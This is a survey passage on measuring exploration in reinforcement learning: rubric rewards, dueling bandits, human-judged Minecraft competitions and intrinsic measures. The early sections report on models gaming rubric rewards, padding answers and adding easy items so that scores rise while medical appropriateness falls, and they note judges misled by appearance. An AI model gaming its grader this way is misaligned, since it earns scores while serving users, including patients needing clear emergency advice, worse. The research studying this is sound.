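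One remedy is to ignore a random 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria at each step, so that a trick for satisfying one criterion doesn't work every time. All the answers in a group are scored on the same remaining criteria. Ignoring about half the criteria raised the average score the stronger judge gave late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 per cent in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 per cent in science. Scores still declined during training, but more slowly. Ordinary training in science peaked at 67.5 per cent, so stopping it there would have given a better result than continuing with the remedy.

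Knowing when to stop training usually requires the expensive judge. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal. They let the model write answers with the rubric in view, then calculate how likely it would be to write the same answers without it. While the model is learning what the rubric describes, the gap between its likelihoods with and without the rubric shrinks. In all four of their main runs, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the three leading models gave the highest score.

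Models often satisfy more criteria by writing longer answers. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a model trained with one judge reached a 4,000-character limit in 97 per cent of its answers, up from 4 per cent before training. With another judge, a penalty for length cut the average answer from 3,869 to 1,815 characters and slightly raised its score. However, length isn't always the underlying problem.

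### Changing how the marks are combined

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the damage in medicine to adding up scores on individual criteria. The researchers scored the four-billion-parameter model on HealthBench in two ways. *Coverage* uses detailed criteria for each question, much like those in the training rubrics. *Appropriateness* uses separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as stating clearly that someone needs emergency care. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. RuscaRL, which shows the model the criteria during practice, reduced appropriateness equally. When told "My baby has a fever", the model trained in the ordinary way wrote nearly 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case.

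When the points for each criterion are added up, a reminder to drink water can add as many points as the right decision about an emergency, and it is much easier to write. The researchers showed this before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points on average. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as the score changed when they rephrased an answer. Shortening the trained model's answers by 42 per cent didn't restore their appropriateness.

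The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups. An answer earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in the group and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. This raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 36.8 and coverage to 35.0. A judge model, not a physician, measured appropriateness, which was still well below the untrained model's 54.1. Simply having the judge read the whole list and give one overall mark worked about as well for appropriateness, recovering nearly 40 per cent of the loss. In this case the list was useful, but marking its items separately and adding up the marks did harm.

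Grouping also introduces a new choice, as the painkiller answers show. With the original weights of 5, 3 and −4, the scores are:

| How the criteria are grouped | Answer one | Answer two |
|---|---|---|
| All separate | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Correct dose together with no invented source | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Correct dose together with when to seek care | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Two people can prefer different answers without changing any of the weights. Someone who thinks of the dose and the advice on seeking care as one medical task will prefer answer two, while someone who thinks a dose is worthless without honest sources will prefer answer one.

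Yu and colleagues use a stricter rule that gives an answer zero if it fails any criterion marked as essential. This resembles the absolute priority a hospital might give to preventing deaths, but it is weaker because training still maximises the average score. A model that scores 0.8 on nine answers in ten and fails an essential criterion on the tenth averages 0.72, so training favours it over a model that always meets the essential criteria and scores 0.6.

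A rising total score can also hide a decline in one aspect of quality. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found that some aspects steadily worsened as the total rubric score rose, and that models favoured the aspects with the most criteria. A rubric with ten criteria about content and one about tone can therefore give content more influence than the rubric's author intended. Xia and colleagues compare answers on each aspect separately before combining the results, which made improvement more stable in their tests on chat, science and medicine.

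### What the author of a rubric still has to decide

The evidence Chen and colleagues collect suggests that good criteria are hard to write. Replacing model-written rubrics with human-written ones improved judge models' accuracy by an average of 27 per cent on 1,147 difficult pairs of answers. In another test, carelessly generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.6 per cent with no rubric to 42.9 per cent. The strongest evidence against itemised scoring comes from one test of legal work, in which rubric scores had a correlation of only 0.150 with the order of quality, while direct comparisons made without a list of criteria reached 0.908.

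Chen and colleagues also cite a proof that for any fixed, finite list of criteria, there is some true reward that the list completely fails to predict. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the proof doesn't show that the goals people care about are rewards of this kind, and most of these systems write a new rubric for each question instead of using one fixed list.

In GRPO, a criterion that every answer in a group meets has no effect on the advantages, however large its weight. As training proceeds, each criterion's influence therefore drifts away from the weight people chose for it. One response is to give more weight to the criteria that still distinguish the answers, but these may not be the important ones, and in Yang and colleagues' medical experiments this approach did worse than leaving the weights alone.

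A good rubric settles part of the original problem. Two teachers who disagree about which of two lessons was better can mark both against the same list and find out whether they saw different things in the lessons or value the same things differently. They can watch the recording again to check what they saw, but the rubric can't determine whose values are right. An official who thinks there is no rate at which gains in reading offset losses in health would find any pair of weights arbitrary. The same problem arises when researchers compare exploration methods by average rubric score.

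However, a rough range of weights may be enough, as it could be for the value the hospital puts on leaving a patient unchanged. If the marks for the painkiller answers are added up, people who think the penalty should be anywhere between 4 and 10 can agree that answer one is better without agreeing on the exact penalty.

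## Measuring exploration when only comparisons are observed

Reward models and rubrics both produce a score, so researchers who accept that score can still compare exploration methods by average reward. The five views first disagree about what to do when there is no score and a judge only picks the better of two results. Each choice is evidence about the hidden reward if there is one, but if order alone is enough, counting wins should be enough to rank the methods. Researchers have studied how much can be learned from counting wins in a problem called the *dueling bandit*.

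### Learning from duels

In a dueling bandit, the agent picks two options at a time and sees only which one won. Suppose a teacher has three ways to open a lesson, A, B and C. She repeatedly films two of them, each with a different class, and a colleague picks the better one. The colleague's choices vary, so the teacher must estimate a win rate for each pair. She can also use the same opening with both classes, which teaches her nothing but gives both the opening she thinks best.

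Yisong Yue and Thorsten Joachims named the duelling bandits problem in 2009, with search engines in mind. A search engine can mix the results of two ranking programs in one list and see which program's result the user clicks. Hilgendorf (2018), in *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments*, cites experiments in which such comparisons measured the quality of search results more reliably than absolute measures of use did.

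Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2013), in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*, adapted UCB to duels. Their algorithm, RUCB, starts each round with an optimistic estimate of how often each option *i* beats each rival *j*:

u_ij = w_ij/(w_ij + w_ji) + √( α·ln t / (w_ij + w_ji) )

Here w_ij is the number of times *i* has beaten *j*, *t* is the round, and α sets how strongly the algorithm explores. The square root is UCB's uncertainty bonus, applied to a pair of options. RUCB picks the champion at random from the options whose estimates are at least 1/2 against every rival. The challenger is the option with the highest estimate of beating the champion. The champion's estimate against itself is set to 1/2, so RUCB compares it with itself only when no rival has a higher estimate.

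Suppose each pair of openings has met 100 times and α is 0.51, which makes the bonus 0.17. A has beaten B 51 times and C 52 times, and B has beaten C 95 times. C's estimate against B is 0.22, so C can't be champion. If A is champion, B's estimate against A is 0.66 and C's is 0.65, so B is the challenger. If B is champion, A is the challenger, so A meets B next in either case.

The guarantee for RUCB assumes that one option beats every other more than half the time. Let Δ_j be that option's win rate against option *j*, minus 1/2. The regret of a round is the average Δ of the two options in it, so it is zero only when the best option meets itself. Zoghi and colleagues prove that total regret grows at most logarithmically, because RUCB stops using an inferior option once its estimates are precise enough. After an initial period, and with high probability, the best option meets option *j* at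 most

4α·ln t / Δ_j²

times. With α at 2, an opening that loses to the best one 60 per cent of the time meets it at most about 11,000 times in a million rounds. If it loses only 51 per cent of the time, the limit is 1.1 million, which is no limit at all.

Zoghi and colleagues set α to 0.51 in their experiments. With that value, three options and a 10 per cent chance of failure, their formula gives an initial period of about 10^183 rounds, compared with six rounds when α is 2. The case for the lower value therefore rests on experiments with simulated clicks for up to 64 ranking programs, in which RUCB had a fifth to a tenth of the regret of the best earlier method. *PARWiS* (2026) notes that RUCB needs a large number of comparisons, so it would not suit a teacher who can film only forty pairs of lessons a year.

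Two runs of such an algorithm can also compare different pairs, because each choice depends on earlier chance results. *Replicable Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Saha and colleagues, 2026) requires that, with probability at least 1 − ρ, two runs with the same internal random numbers pick the same pair in every round, even though the judge's answers differ. It gives the first algorithms that meet this requirement while regret per round still falls towards zero. Their regret bounds for a fixed list of options grow with 1/ρ², so halving the permitted chance of a mismatch quadruples the bound.

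### Strong and weak regret

The average of the two gaps is called *strong regret*. *Weak regret* counts only the better option in each duel:

strong regret = (Δ_i + Δ_j)/2

weak regret = the smaller of Δ_i and Δ_j

*Dueling Bandits with Weak Regret* (Chen and Frazier, 2017) gives the example of a food app that recommends restaurants. Weak regret is appropriate there because a customer who sees two restaurants loses nothing if one is her favourite. The teacher needs strong regret, because a class that gets a poor opening doesn't benefit when another class gets a good one.

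Strong and weak regret can rank exploration methods differently. Suppose the best of three options beats the middle one 60 per cent of the time and the worst 90 per cent of the time. A method that always pairs the best with the worst has a strong regret of 0.2 per round and a weak regret of zero. A method that always pairs the middle option with itself has a strong regret and a weak regret of 0.1 per round. The second method therefore has lower strong regret but higher weak regret than the first.

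Weak regret also makes exploration cheaper, because the best option can occupy one place in the duel while the agent tries others in the second. Chen and Frazier's algorithm, Winner Stays, uses this. It keeps a running count of each option's wins minus its losses and pairs the two options with the highest counts, favouring the previous pair in a tie. The winner therefore stays on to meet new challengers. If we count one unit of regret for every round without the best option, the expected total never exceeds

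N/(2p − 1)² + p·N²/(2p − 1)³

however long the algorithm runs. *N* is the number of options and *p* is the win rate of the better option in the most closely matched pair. For three options this comes to 750 when *p* is 0.6, but about 581,000 when *p* is 0.51. Strong regret can't stay below a fixed limit in this way. *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (2015) cites proofs that in the worst case it must grow in proportion to the number of options times the logarithm of the number of rounds.

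### Four definitions of the best option

Both kinds of regret need a best option to measure against, and researchers have defined it in at least four ways:

- The *Condorcet winner* beats every other option more than half the time.
- The *Copeland winner* beats the largest number of other options.
- The *Borda winner* has the highest average win rate against the others.
- The *von Neumann winner* is a set of probabilities for choosing among the options, such that the resulting choice wins at least half the time against any single option.

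Suppose the true win rates of the teacher's three openings are:

| Opening | Against A | Against B | Against C | Openings it beats | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.51 | 0.51 | 2 | 0.51 |
| B | 0.49 | – | 0.95 | 1 | 0.72 |
| C | 0.49 | 0.05 | – | 0 | 0.27 |

A is the Condorcet winner and so also the Copeland winner. Always choosing A is the von Neumann winner. But B is the Borda winner, with a score of 0.72 against 0.51 for A.

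Suppose one exploration method settles on A and another settles on B. The first has no Condorcet regret but a Borda regret of 0.21 per round. The second has a Condorcet regret of 0.01 per round and no Borda regret. Over 10,000 more rounds, a researcher who uses Condorcet regret will report 0 for the first method and 100 for the second, while one who uses Borda regret will report 2,100 and 0. Both researchers know all the win rates exactly, so more duels won't make them agree on which method explored better.

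Jamieson, Katariya and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Dueling Bandits*, use a similar example, about T-shirt designs, to argue for the Borda winner. They think a design that nearly everyone prefers to most of the others should win even if it narrowly loses to one of them. They add that the Borda winner is less sensitive to errors. A small error in measuring A's win rate against B could make A appear to lose to B, whereas B's lead in average win rate is large.

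Zoghi and colleagues argue for the Condorcet winner. People who can choose between A and B prefer A, so it doesn't matter how either does against C. This is convincing if C is an opening the teacher tried and would never use again. If C is how most of her colleagues open their lessons, it matters a good deal that B clearly beats C and A barely does. The win rates don't show which case applies, so the teacher has to decide what the comparison is for.

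The two definitions also require different exploration. The number of duels needed to tell two options apart grows roughly with one over the square of the gap between them. This gives about 23 duels for the Borda gap of 0.21 and 10,000 for the Condorcet gap of 0.01, so B is much easier to identify as the Borda winner than A is as the Condorcet winner. But B's advantage in the Borda score comes from duels against C, so the teacher has to keep using C to discover it. *Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2020) proves that this need increases regret when win rates can change unpredictably from round to round. The lowest achievable Borda regret after *T* rounds then grows as T^(2/3), compared with √T for ordinary bandits with rewards. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the regret is 10,000 instead of 1,000.

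Such disagreements also occur outside invented examples. Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues (2015), in *Copeland Dueling Bandits*, sampled thousands of sets of ranking programs from a collection of 136 and simulated the clicks of users looking for general information. The Copeland and Borda winners were the same in only 51 per cent of the sets. The Copeland winner was almost always among the options in the von Neumann winner.

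### Preferences that run in a circle

Suppose instead that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a win rate of 0.6. Every opening loses to one of the others, so there is no Condorcet winner. All three tie as Copeland winners, with one victory each, and as Borda winners, with an average win rate of 0.5.

The von Neumann winner is an even mixture, in which the teacher picks each opening with probability 1/3. To see why, let *a*, *b* and *c* be the probabilities of picking A, B and C. Against A, the mixture wins with probability

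0.5a + 0.4b + 0.6c = 0.5 + 0.1(c − b)

which is at least 1/2 only if *c* is at least as large as *b*. By the same reasoning, B as an opponent requires *a* to be at least as large as *c*, and C requires *b* to be at least as large as *a*. The three must therefore be equal.

Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues prove in *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015) that a von Neumann winner always exists. They treat the win rates as a game in which two players each secretly choose an option, and the player whose option wins the duel takes a point from the other. Neither player has an advantage, so von Neumann's theorem on such games implies that there is a way of choosing at random that doesn't lose on average to any opponent.

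They also show that the Borda and Copeland winners can change when the same option is listed twice. If the teacher lists A under two names, C now beats two of its three rivals and has an average win rate of 0.53, so it wins by both definitions. The von Neumann winner still uses A a third of the time, split between its two names. This stability is useful when an agent must choose among thousands of policies, many of which may behave identically.

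The definition again affects which exploration method looks better. A method that settles on A has no Borda or Copeland regret. But C would beat A 60 per cent of the time, so the method loses 0.1 per round against its strongest rival, while a method that keeps using all three openings equally loses nothing by that measure. Choosing at random every morning guarantees only that no single opening would win more than half its duels against the mixture. In practice the mixtures are small. Among more than a million sets of win rates that Dudík and colleagues took from search data, no von Neumann winner used more than five options, and most used one or three.

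Algorithms designed for problems with a Condorcet winner can fail badly when there isn't one. Once RUCB has estimated the three win rates accurately, no opening qualifies as champion, so it keeps picking one at random. On five ranking programs with no Condorcet winner, Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues found that RUCB's regret against the Copeland winner grew in proportion to the number of rounds. Their own algorithm picks an option that might still be the Copeland winner, then pairs it with an opponent likely to show that it isn't. Its regret grew only logarithmically. To find a von Neumann winner, Dudík and colleagues run two copies of a bandit algorithm against each other, each receiving a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Wang and colleagues show that the same approach works for tasks with many steps if the judge looks only at the final result.

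How common cycles are depends on the options and the judges. In one set of search data, Zoghi and colleagues found a Condorcet winner in over 97 per cent of the possible subsets, whatever their size. A complete order became rare as the subsets grew, but a cycle among lesser options doesn't stop another option from beating them all. In their other data set, with 136 ranking programs, Condorcet winners quickly became rarer as options were added.

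A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even if each member is consistent. Suppose a third of the colleagues rank the openings A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

### Whether a true utility removes the conflict

The four definitions agree if a hidden reward function determines the win rates. Suppose each opening has a true utility, and its chance of winning a duel depends only on the difference in utility, through a link function that rises with the difference. If A has higher utility than B, its lead over any third opening C is larger than B's, so A beats C more often than B does. The opening with the highest utility therefore beats every rival and has the highest average win rate, so all four definitions pick it. Neither example could occur under this assumption. If A beats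 B 51 per cent of the time and B beats C 95 per cent, A must beat C more than 95 per cent of the time, not 51.

This determines which option is best, but researchers can still disagree about which exploration method is better. Suppose three openings are worth 0, 1 and 3 and the link function is logistic, so that the best one beats the middle one 88 per cent of the time and the worst 95 per cent. Before settling on the best opening, one method compares the worst with itself for 100 rounds, and another compares the middle one with itself for 130 rounds. The first has a regret of about 45 and the second about 50, so the first seems better. However, the first lost 300 in utility and the second lost 260. A researcher who knows the link function can convert the win rates back into utility and correct the ranking. Without the link function, the regret measures only how often a judge would have preferred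 the best opening.

Some recent algorithms score options on a common scale. *Duel-Evolve* (2026) assumes that each answer from a language model has a hidden utility and estimates it from the model's own comparisons between answers. *Lipschitz Dueling Bandits over Continuous Action Spaces* (Sharma, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies options that vary continuously, such as the length of a recap. Its method compares every option tried in a round with the same reference option, which turns wins into comparable scores.

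Whether real judgements fit a single utility is partly an empirical question. Cycles are fairly rare in people's judgements:

- In *Ordering motivation and Likert scale ratings*, participants compared their motives in pairs, and 8 per cent of the sets of three were inconsistent. When they compared ages, heights and weights, which certainly have an order, the figure was still 2.6 per cent.
- *Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation Research* reports an average of 4 per cent among 94 students, who could also answer "equally important". Random answers would have produced about 52 per cent.
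- Schmidt and Stolpe (2011), in *Transitivity in health utility measurement*, found no substantial or systematic cycles in choices between states of health once they allowed for mistakes.

Results for language models vary more. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested three older models as judges of long answers and found cycles in 4.7 per cent of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2 per cent for Llama-4 and 15.3 per cent for Gemini-2.5. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) compared 20 models and found fewer cycles in the more capable ones, with a correlation of −0.67 on one set of questions. Part of the difference may arise because weaker models tend to favour whichever option appears in a certain position. Without the models that did this most, the correlation was −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant.

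Some cycles may come from a mix of several consistent orderings instead of from confusion. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains language models' cycles this way. *TASTE* (2026) proposes a test for human judges, in this case designers. Cycles should be rarer than random choices would produce if the designers share one ordering and differ only by random error, and more common if they form rival factions. Finding out what each faction wants is harder. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that comparisons between two answers can't identify the different types of judge, and that people would have to rank at least three.

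A low rate of cycles also doesn't establish that a true utility exists. The teacher's first set of win rates contains no cycle, yet no single utility fits it. A better test is whether the best option beats a weak rival at least as often as the middle option does. Zoghi and colleagues report that every set of ranking programs in their experiments failed a requirement of this kind, even though nearly all subsets had a Condorcet winner.

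Engineers who fit a reward model to such data still get a score for each option. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proves that when every pair is compared equally often, scores fitted with the Bradley-Terry model rank the options in the same order as their Borda scores. For the teacher's first three openings, the fitted scores are about 0.62 for B, 0 for A and −0.71 for C. These scores imply that B beats A 65 per cent of the time, when it actually wins 49 per cent. An engineer who ranks exploration methods by this learned reward is therefore judging them by the Borda winner, probably without knowing that the choice of winner is disputed.

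## Comparing agents by human judgement and by task-free measures

The experiments with ranking programs relied on simulated clicks. In 2021 and 2022, a group of researchers ran two competitions in which people judged the duels and the tasks had no score. Other researchers have tried to do without judges by measuring how widely an agent explores, whatever its task. Both approaches give researchers something to plot in place of average reward.

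### Four tasks stated in words

Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed the competition because the goal is too easy to guess in the usual test games. In many Atari games, an agent that does the wrong thing dies or gets stuck, so even an agent trained only on curiosity, which never sees the score, tends to score well. Minecraft players pursue many different goals, so it is much harder to infer from the game what an agent is supposed to do.

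Entrants got no reward function, only recordings of people doing each task and a description in words. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, reprint the descriptions from the second competition, which amount to the following:

- Find a cave within three minutes, without digging down from the surface.
- Build a beautiful waterfall in the mountains within five minutes, then move to a good spot and take a scenic picture of it.
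- Build a pen next to a village house within five minutes and get at least two animals of the same kind into it, without harming the village.
- Build a house in the style of the village within twelve minutes, without harming the village, and give a brief tour of it.

The organisers ran every agent in the same test worlds. They then showed a judge videos of two agents attempting the same task in the same world, and the judge decided which had done better or called a draw.

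### From wins to ratings

To turn these judgements into scores, the organisers used TrueSkill, a rating system for players of competitive games. It describes each agent's skill by a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which shows how uncertain the rating still is. *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (2025) gives the usual starting values as 25 and 25/3. An agent's performance in a match is its skill plus random noise with standard deviation β, and the better performance wins. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the update for agent *i* after it beats agent *j*:

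μ_i ← μ_i + (σ_i²/c)·v(t)

σ_i² ← σ_i²·[1 − (σ_i²/c²)·w(t)]

Here c is √(2β² + σ_i² + σ_j²) and t is (μ_i − μ_j)/c. v(t) is the height of the normal curve at t divided by the area under the curve to the left of t, and w(t) is v(t)·(v(t) + t). If two new agents meet and β is 25/6, the winner's mean rises from 25 to 29.2, the loser's falls to 20.8, and both standard deviations shrink from 8.3 to 7.2. When a strong favourite wins, v(t) is small and the ratings hardly move. The organisers can also use the standard deviations to decide which agents need more matches.

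TrueSkill assumes that each agent has one true skill and that the difference between two agents' skills determines their chances of winning, using a normal curve instead of a logistic one. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, all at the same rate, their ratings end up about equal, as if the pattern were due to chance.

### How one task decided the 2021 competition

Ten teams entered all four tasks in 2021. The organisers shifted the ratings on each task so that they averaged zero. They then divided them by their standard deviation across entrants, or by 1 if the standard deviation was smaller than that. Without this lower limit, tiny differences could have counted for a lot on a task where everyone did equally badly. The results for the top four teams and the organisers' own baseline, which simply imitated the recordings, were:

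| Task | KAIROS | obsidian | NotYourRL | mina | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | −0.23 | 1.07 | 0.44 | 0.80 | −0.26 |
| Waterfall | 2.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 | −0.71 | −0.43 |
| Animal pen | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.59 | −0.08 | −0.04 |
| House | −0.06 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.18 | −0.12 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.05 | −0.21 |

KAIROS won because of its score on the waterfall task. On the other three tasks it averaged −0.05, which would have put it fourth, behind obsidian at 0.74 and NotYourRL at 0.69. Its agent learned to walk around from the recordings but followed human-written steps for much of the rest. The organisers had given all four tasks equal weight, and a different weighting could have produced a different winner.

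The order of the top three is also uncertain. After thousands of comparisons, a typical rating still had a standard deviation of about 0.7. If the errors on the four tasks are independent, the standard deviation is up to 0.35 for a team's average and up to 0.5 for the difference between two averages. Neighbouring teams in the top three are only 0.06 apart, and Shah and colleagues accept that another round of judging might have reordered them. The gap between third and fourth place, which they consider large, is 0.50, only about one standard deviation. On the house task, all eleven entries lie within 0.30 of each other, so the ratings show no real difference between them. The judges called 80 per cent of that year's matches a draw.

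A reward model can be accurate without being useful for training, as NotYourRL found. The team had no time to collect human judgements, so it labelled pairs of clips automatically, always ranking clips of people above clips of the agent, clips of the agent above clips of random actions, and later clips above earlier ones. The reward model predicted these labels with over 80 per cent accuracy on all four tasks, but training on it didn't visibly improve the agent's behaviour, and the team left the model out of its entry. The team suspected that the good and bad examples were easy to tell apart but contained too little information about the task. If so, the model could have learned to recognise a human player without learning what makes a good waterfall.

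### People, trained agents and random actions

In 2022 the organisers recruited judges through Amazon's crowdworking site and required them to pass a short test on Minecraft. They also made the judges explain each choice, which helped them find and remove 417 careless answers. This left 3,049 comparisons by 65 people, which took 273 hours. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *BEDD*, published them as a dataset covering 17 agents, including two expert players and an agent that acted at random. The average scores over the four tasks included:

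| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Second expert player | 2.43 |
| First expert player | 2.17 |
| GoUp, the winning team | 0.73 |
| UniTeam, in second place | 0.13 |
| Baseline trained to imitate people | −0.32 |
| Random actions | −1.35 |

A rating, like a reward learned from comparisons, reflects how reliably one agent beats another, not by how much. So although GoUp's score is more than halfway from random actions to the experts, its agent may not have learned more than half of what the experts could do.

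The scores also depend on who else took part. The baseline scored −0.21 in 2021 and −0.32 in 2022, but the lower score doesn't mean that it got worse. The 2022 version started from a model that could already find its way around Minecraft, and it competed against different agents, including experts.

Adding agents can even reverse the order of two existing ones. Suppose X is 3 points ahead of Y on the waterfall and 2 points behind on the cave, and the organisers divide by 1 on both tasks. X's average is then 0.5 higher than Y's. The organisers then add some experts, who are far ahead on the waterfall but hardly better at finding caves. This doubles the divisor for the waterfall, so X's lead there shrinks to 1.5 while its deficit on the cave stays at 2. Y's average is now 0.25 higher than X's, although neither agent has changed and the results of their earlier matches are the same.

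Human judgement is also expensive. The organisers spent $14,849.16 on the 2022 comparisons, or about $4.87 each. On the ten-armed testbed, a computer generates two million rewards for a single method at almost no cost. At the 2022 rate, two million human judgements would cost about $9.7 million and take nearly 180,000 hours. The organisers could only afford to judge finished agents, so they didn't find out how well each agent performed during training. In the 2021 competition, volunteers provided the judgements for a public leaderboard, but they made too few comparisons, and its ranking was completely different from the final one.

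### How agents do on these tasks now

Trained agents have since become much better at finding caves and somewhat better at making waterfalls. Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, describe an agent called Mirror that needs no reward function. One model, fine-tuned on videos of people doing the task, generates a short video of what should happen next. A second model works out which keys and mouse movements would make it happen, and learns this from five hours of its own play. In another version, the second model learned from records of the keys that human players pressed. Ryu and colleagues counted successes instead of holding matches:

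| Task | Mirror, own play | Mirror, human key presses | GoUp | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 82% | 91% | 36% | 95% |
| Waterfall | 36% | 45% | 36% | 100% |
| Animal pen | 0% | 0% | 18% | 95% |
| House | 0% | 0% | 91% | 100% |

GoUp uses prewritten sequences of actions for everything except finding the cave. None of the agents that learned their behaviour succeeded with the pen or the house. The agents' percentages are all multiples of one eleventh, which would fit a single attempt in each of the benchmark's eleven test worlds. If so, an agent scoring 91 per cent found the cave in only one more world than an agent scoring 82 per cent.

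Success rates can be compared from year to year because they don't depend on the other agents, but they leave out some of what the judges saw. GoUp's success rate for houses is close to that of people, yet in the 2022 matches its houses scored 1.11, while the experts' scored 2.28 and 2.34. The success rate counts only whether an agent built a house, so a house that suits the village earns no extra credit.

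Other recent Minecraft tests score agents without judges. *MineCEraft* (2026) uses rules to grade structures built by language models, and *EviCraft* (2026) gives each of 22 milestones in survival play a fixed value between 10 and 300 points. As with any rubric, someone had to decide what would earn points and how many.

### Whether judges reward appearance

A judge who watches a video can only reward what it shows. Shah and colleagues warned in their proposal that judges might overlook what matters or give too much weight to what doesn't. They thought this was harmless in a competition, where entrants are supposed to please the judges, but said that in real applications someone must make sure the judgements are related to real value. The robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object shows how judges can be misled. In Minecraft, a house with no back wall may look finished from the path,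 which is presumably why the task includes a tour.

The extra questions in the 2022 dataset help explain the judges' choices. GoUp's agent came closer to the experts at making a waterfall than at choosing a good place for it or taking a good picture. Appearance is part of the task when a waterfall is supposed to be beautiful, but for a pen it matters more whether the animals can get out, which a researcher can check directly.

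The 2021 organisers held separate matches to find the most human-like agent, and KAIROS won those too. The judges may have mistaken human-like movement for success, or the agent may have looked human because it did the task well. A researcher could find out which by showing judges pairs of videos in which the more human-like agent fails.

### Three measures that need no task

Researchers often train agents on *intrinsic rewards*, which a program calculates from the agent's own experience instead of from its success at a task. The same quantities can measure how an agent has behaved. Matusch, Ba and Hafner studied three of them in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards* (2020).

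*Input entropy* measures how varied the agent's observations are. If the agent spends a share p_i of its time seeing input *i*, then

input entropy = −Σ_i p_i·ln p_i

An agent that stays in one room scores 0, and one that divides its time equally among four rooms scores ln 4, or about 1.39.

*Information gain* measures how much the agent's experience reduces uncertainty about how its environment works:

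information gain = H(beliefs before) − H(beliefs after)

where H is again entropy. Opening a door for the first time reveals where it leads, and opening it again usually reveals nothing new.

*Empowerment* measures how much the agent's actions affect what it sees next. If it sees *x*, takes action *a* and then sees x′,

empowerment = H(a | x) − H(a | x, x′)

The first term is the uncertainty about which action the agent will take, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once we know what happened next. Suppose an agent presses four buttons equally often. If each button leads to a different picture, we can tell from the picture which one it pressed, so its empowerment is ln 4. If two buttons turn a light on and the other two turn it off, the agent's empowerment is ln 2. If none of the buttons does anything, it is 0. In this version of the measure, an agent that always presses the same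 button also scores 0, because it doesn't use its other options.

### What the measures agree with

Matusch and colleagues recorded up to seven agents in three Atari games and a Minecraft task that rewards collecting wood. One agent did nothing and one acted at random. One learned from the task's reward, and the rest used two kinds of curiosity, either alone or together with the reward. This produced 2.1 billion steps of experience. The researchers shrank every picture to eight by eight squares with four levels of brightness so that they could count how often each picture occurred.

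They also calculated each agent's *human similarity* from the pictures that it and human players had seen. This is the number of different pictures that both saw, divided by the number that at least one of them saw. Across 26 combinations of agent and game, the correlations were:

| Correlation | Input entropy | Information gain | Empowerment | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With human similarity | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
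| With task reward | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Matusch and colleagues conclude that intrinsic rewards may be better than task rewards for designing agents that behave like people. The high correlations with human similarity are weaker evidence for this than they look. An agent can visit the same places as people without acting like them. The agent that did nothing came last on almost every measure, which raises all the correlations. Three of the four games were Atari games, where exploring often earns points.

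Input entropy and information gain were most clearly misleading in Minecraft, where the random agent scored highest on both. Its input entropy was 16.2, against 14.8 to 15.4 for the three trained agents. Matusch and colleagues think this is because moving the camera at random produces many different pictures. Empowerment did distinguish the random agent, which had the lowest value of the agents that acted at all. In the Atari game Breakout, however, the random agent had the highest empowerment, because almost every action moves the paddle.

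The result also depends on what counts as a different observation. Suppose one agent stays in one room and sees eight views of it, while another visits four rooms and sees one view of each, and each agent sees its views equally often. If every view counts as different, their entropies are 2.08 and 1.39, and the first agent seems to have explored more. If only rooms count, the first agent's entropy is 0 and the second's is still 1.39. Grouping observations means deciding which differences matter, and without a task there may be no obvious way to decide.

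In an extreme case, entropy can score an agent higher for watching noise than for exploring. An agent watching a television that shows a thousand random pictures equally often gets an entropy of 6.9 nats, while an agent that visits a hundred different rooms equally often gets only 4.6. Empowerment avoids this mistake because the agent's actions don't affect the pictures. Information gain should avoid it too, because an agent that has understood that the pictures are random has nothing more to learn from them. But many practical versions, including the one Matusch and colleagues used, count every change of picture the agent hasn't seen before as something learned.

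### How people explore without a reward

*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du et al., 2025) compares people and agents in Crafter, a game like Minecraft but simpler. The researchers analysed the play of 24 adults and 26 children, who had up to 20 minutes and were shown no goal or score. They measured progress by a list of achievements the players didn't know about, such as collecting wood or making tools. They also trained two agents on intrinsic rewards and one on a reward for these achievements.

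Adults explored better than the two agents trained on intrinsic rewards, which needed over a hundred times as many steps to reach similar results. One of these agents was trained to maximise a form of entropy but ended with lower entropy than the other trained agents, so rewarding a quantity does not always increase it.

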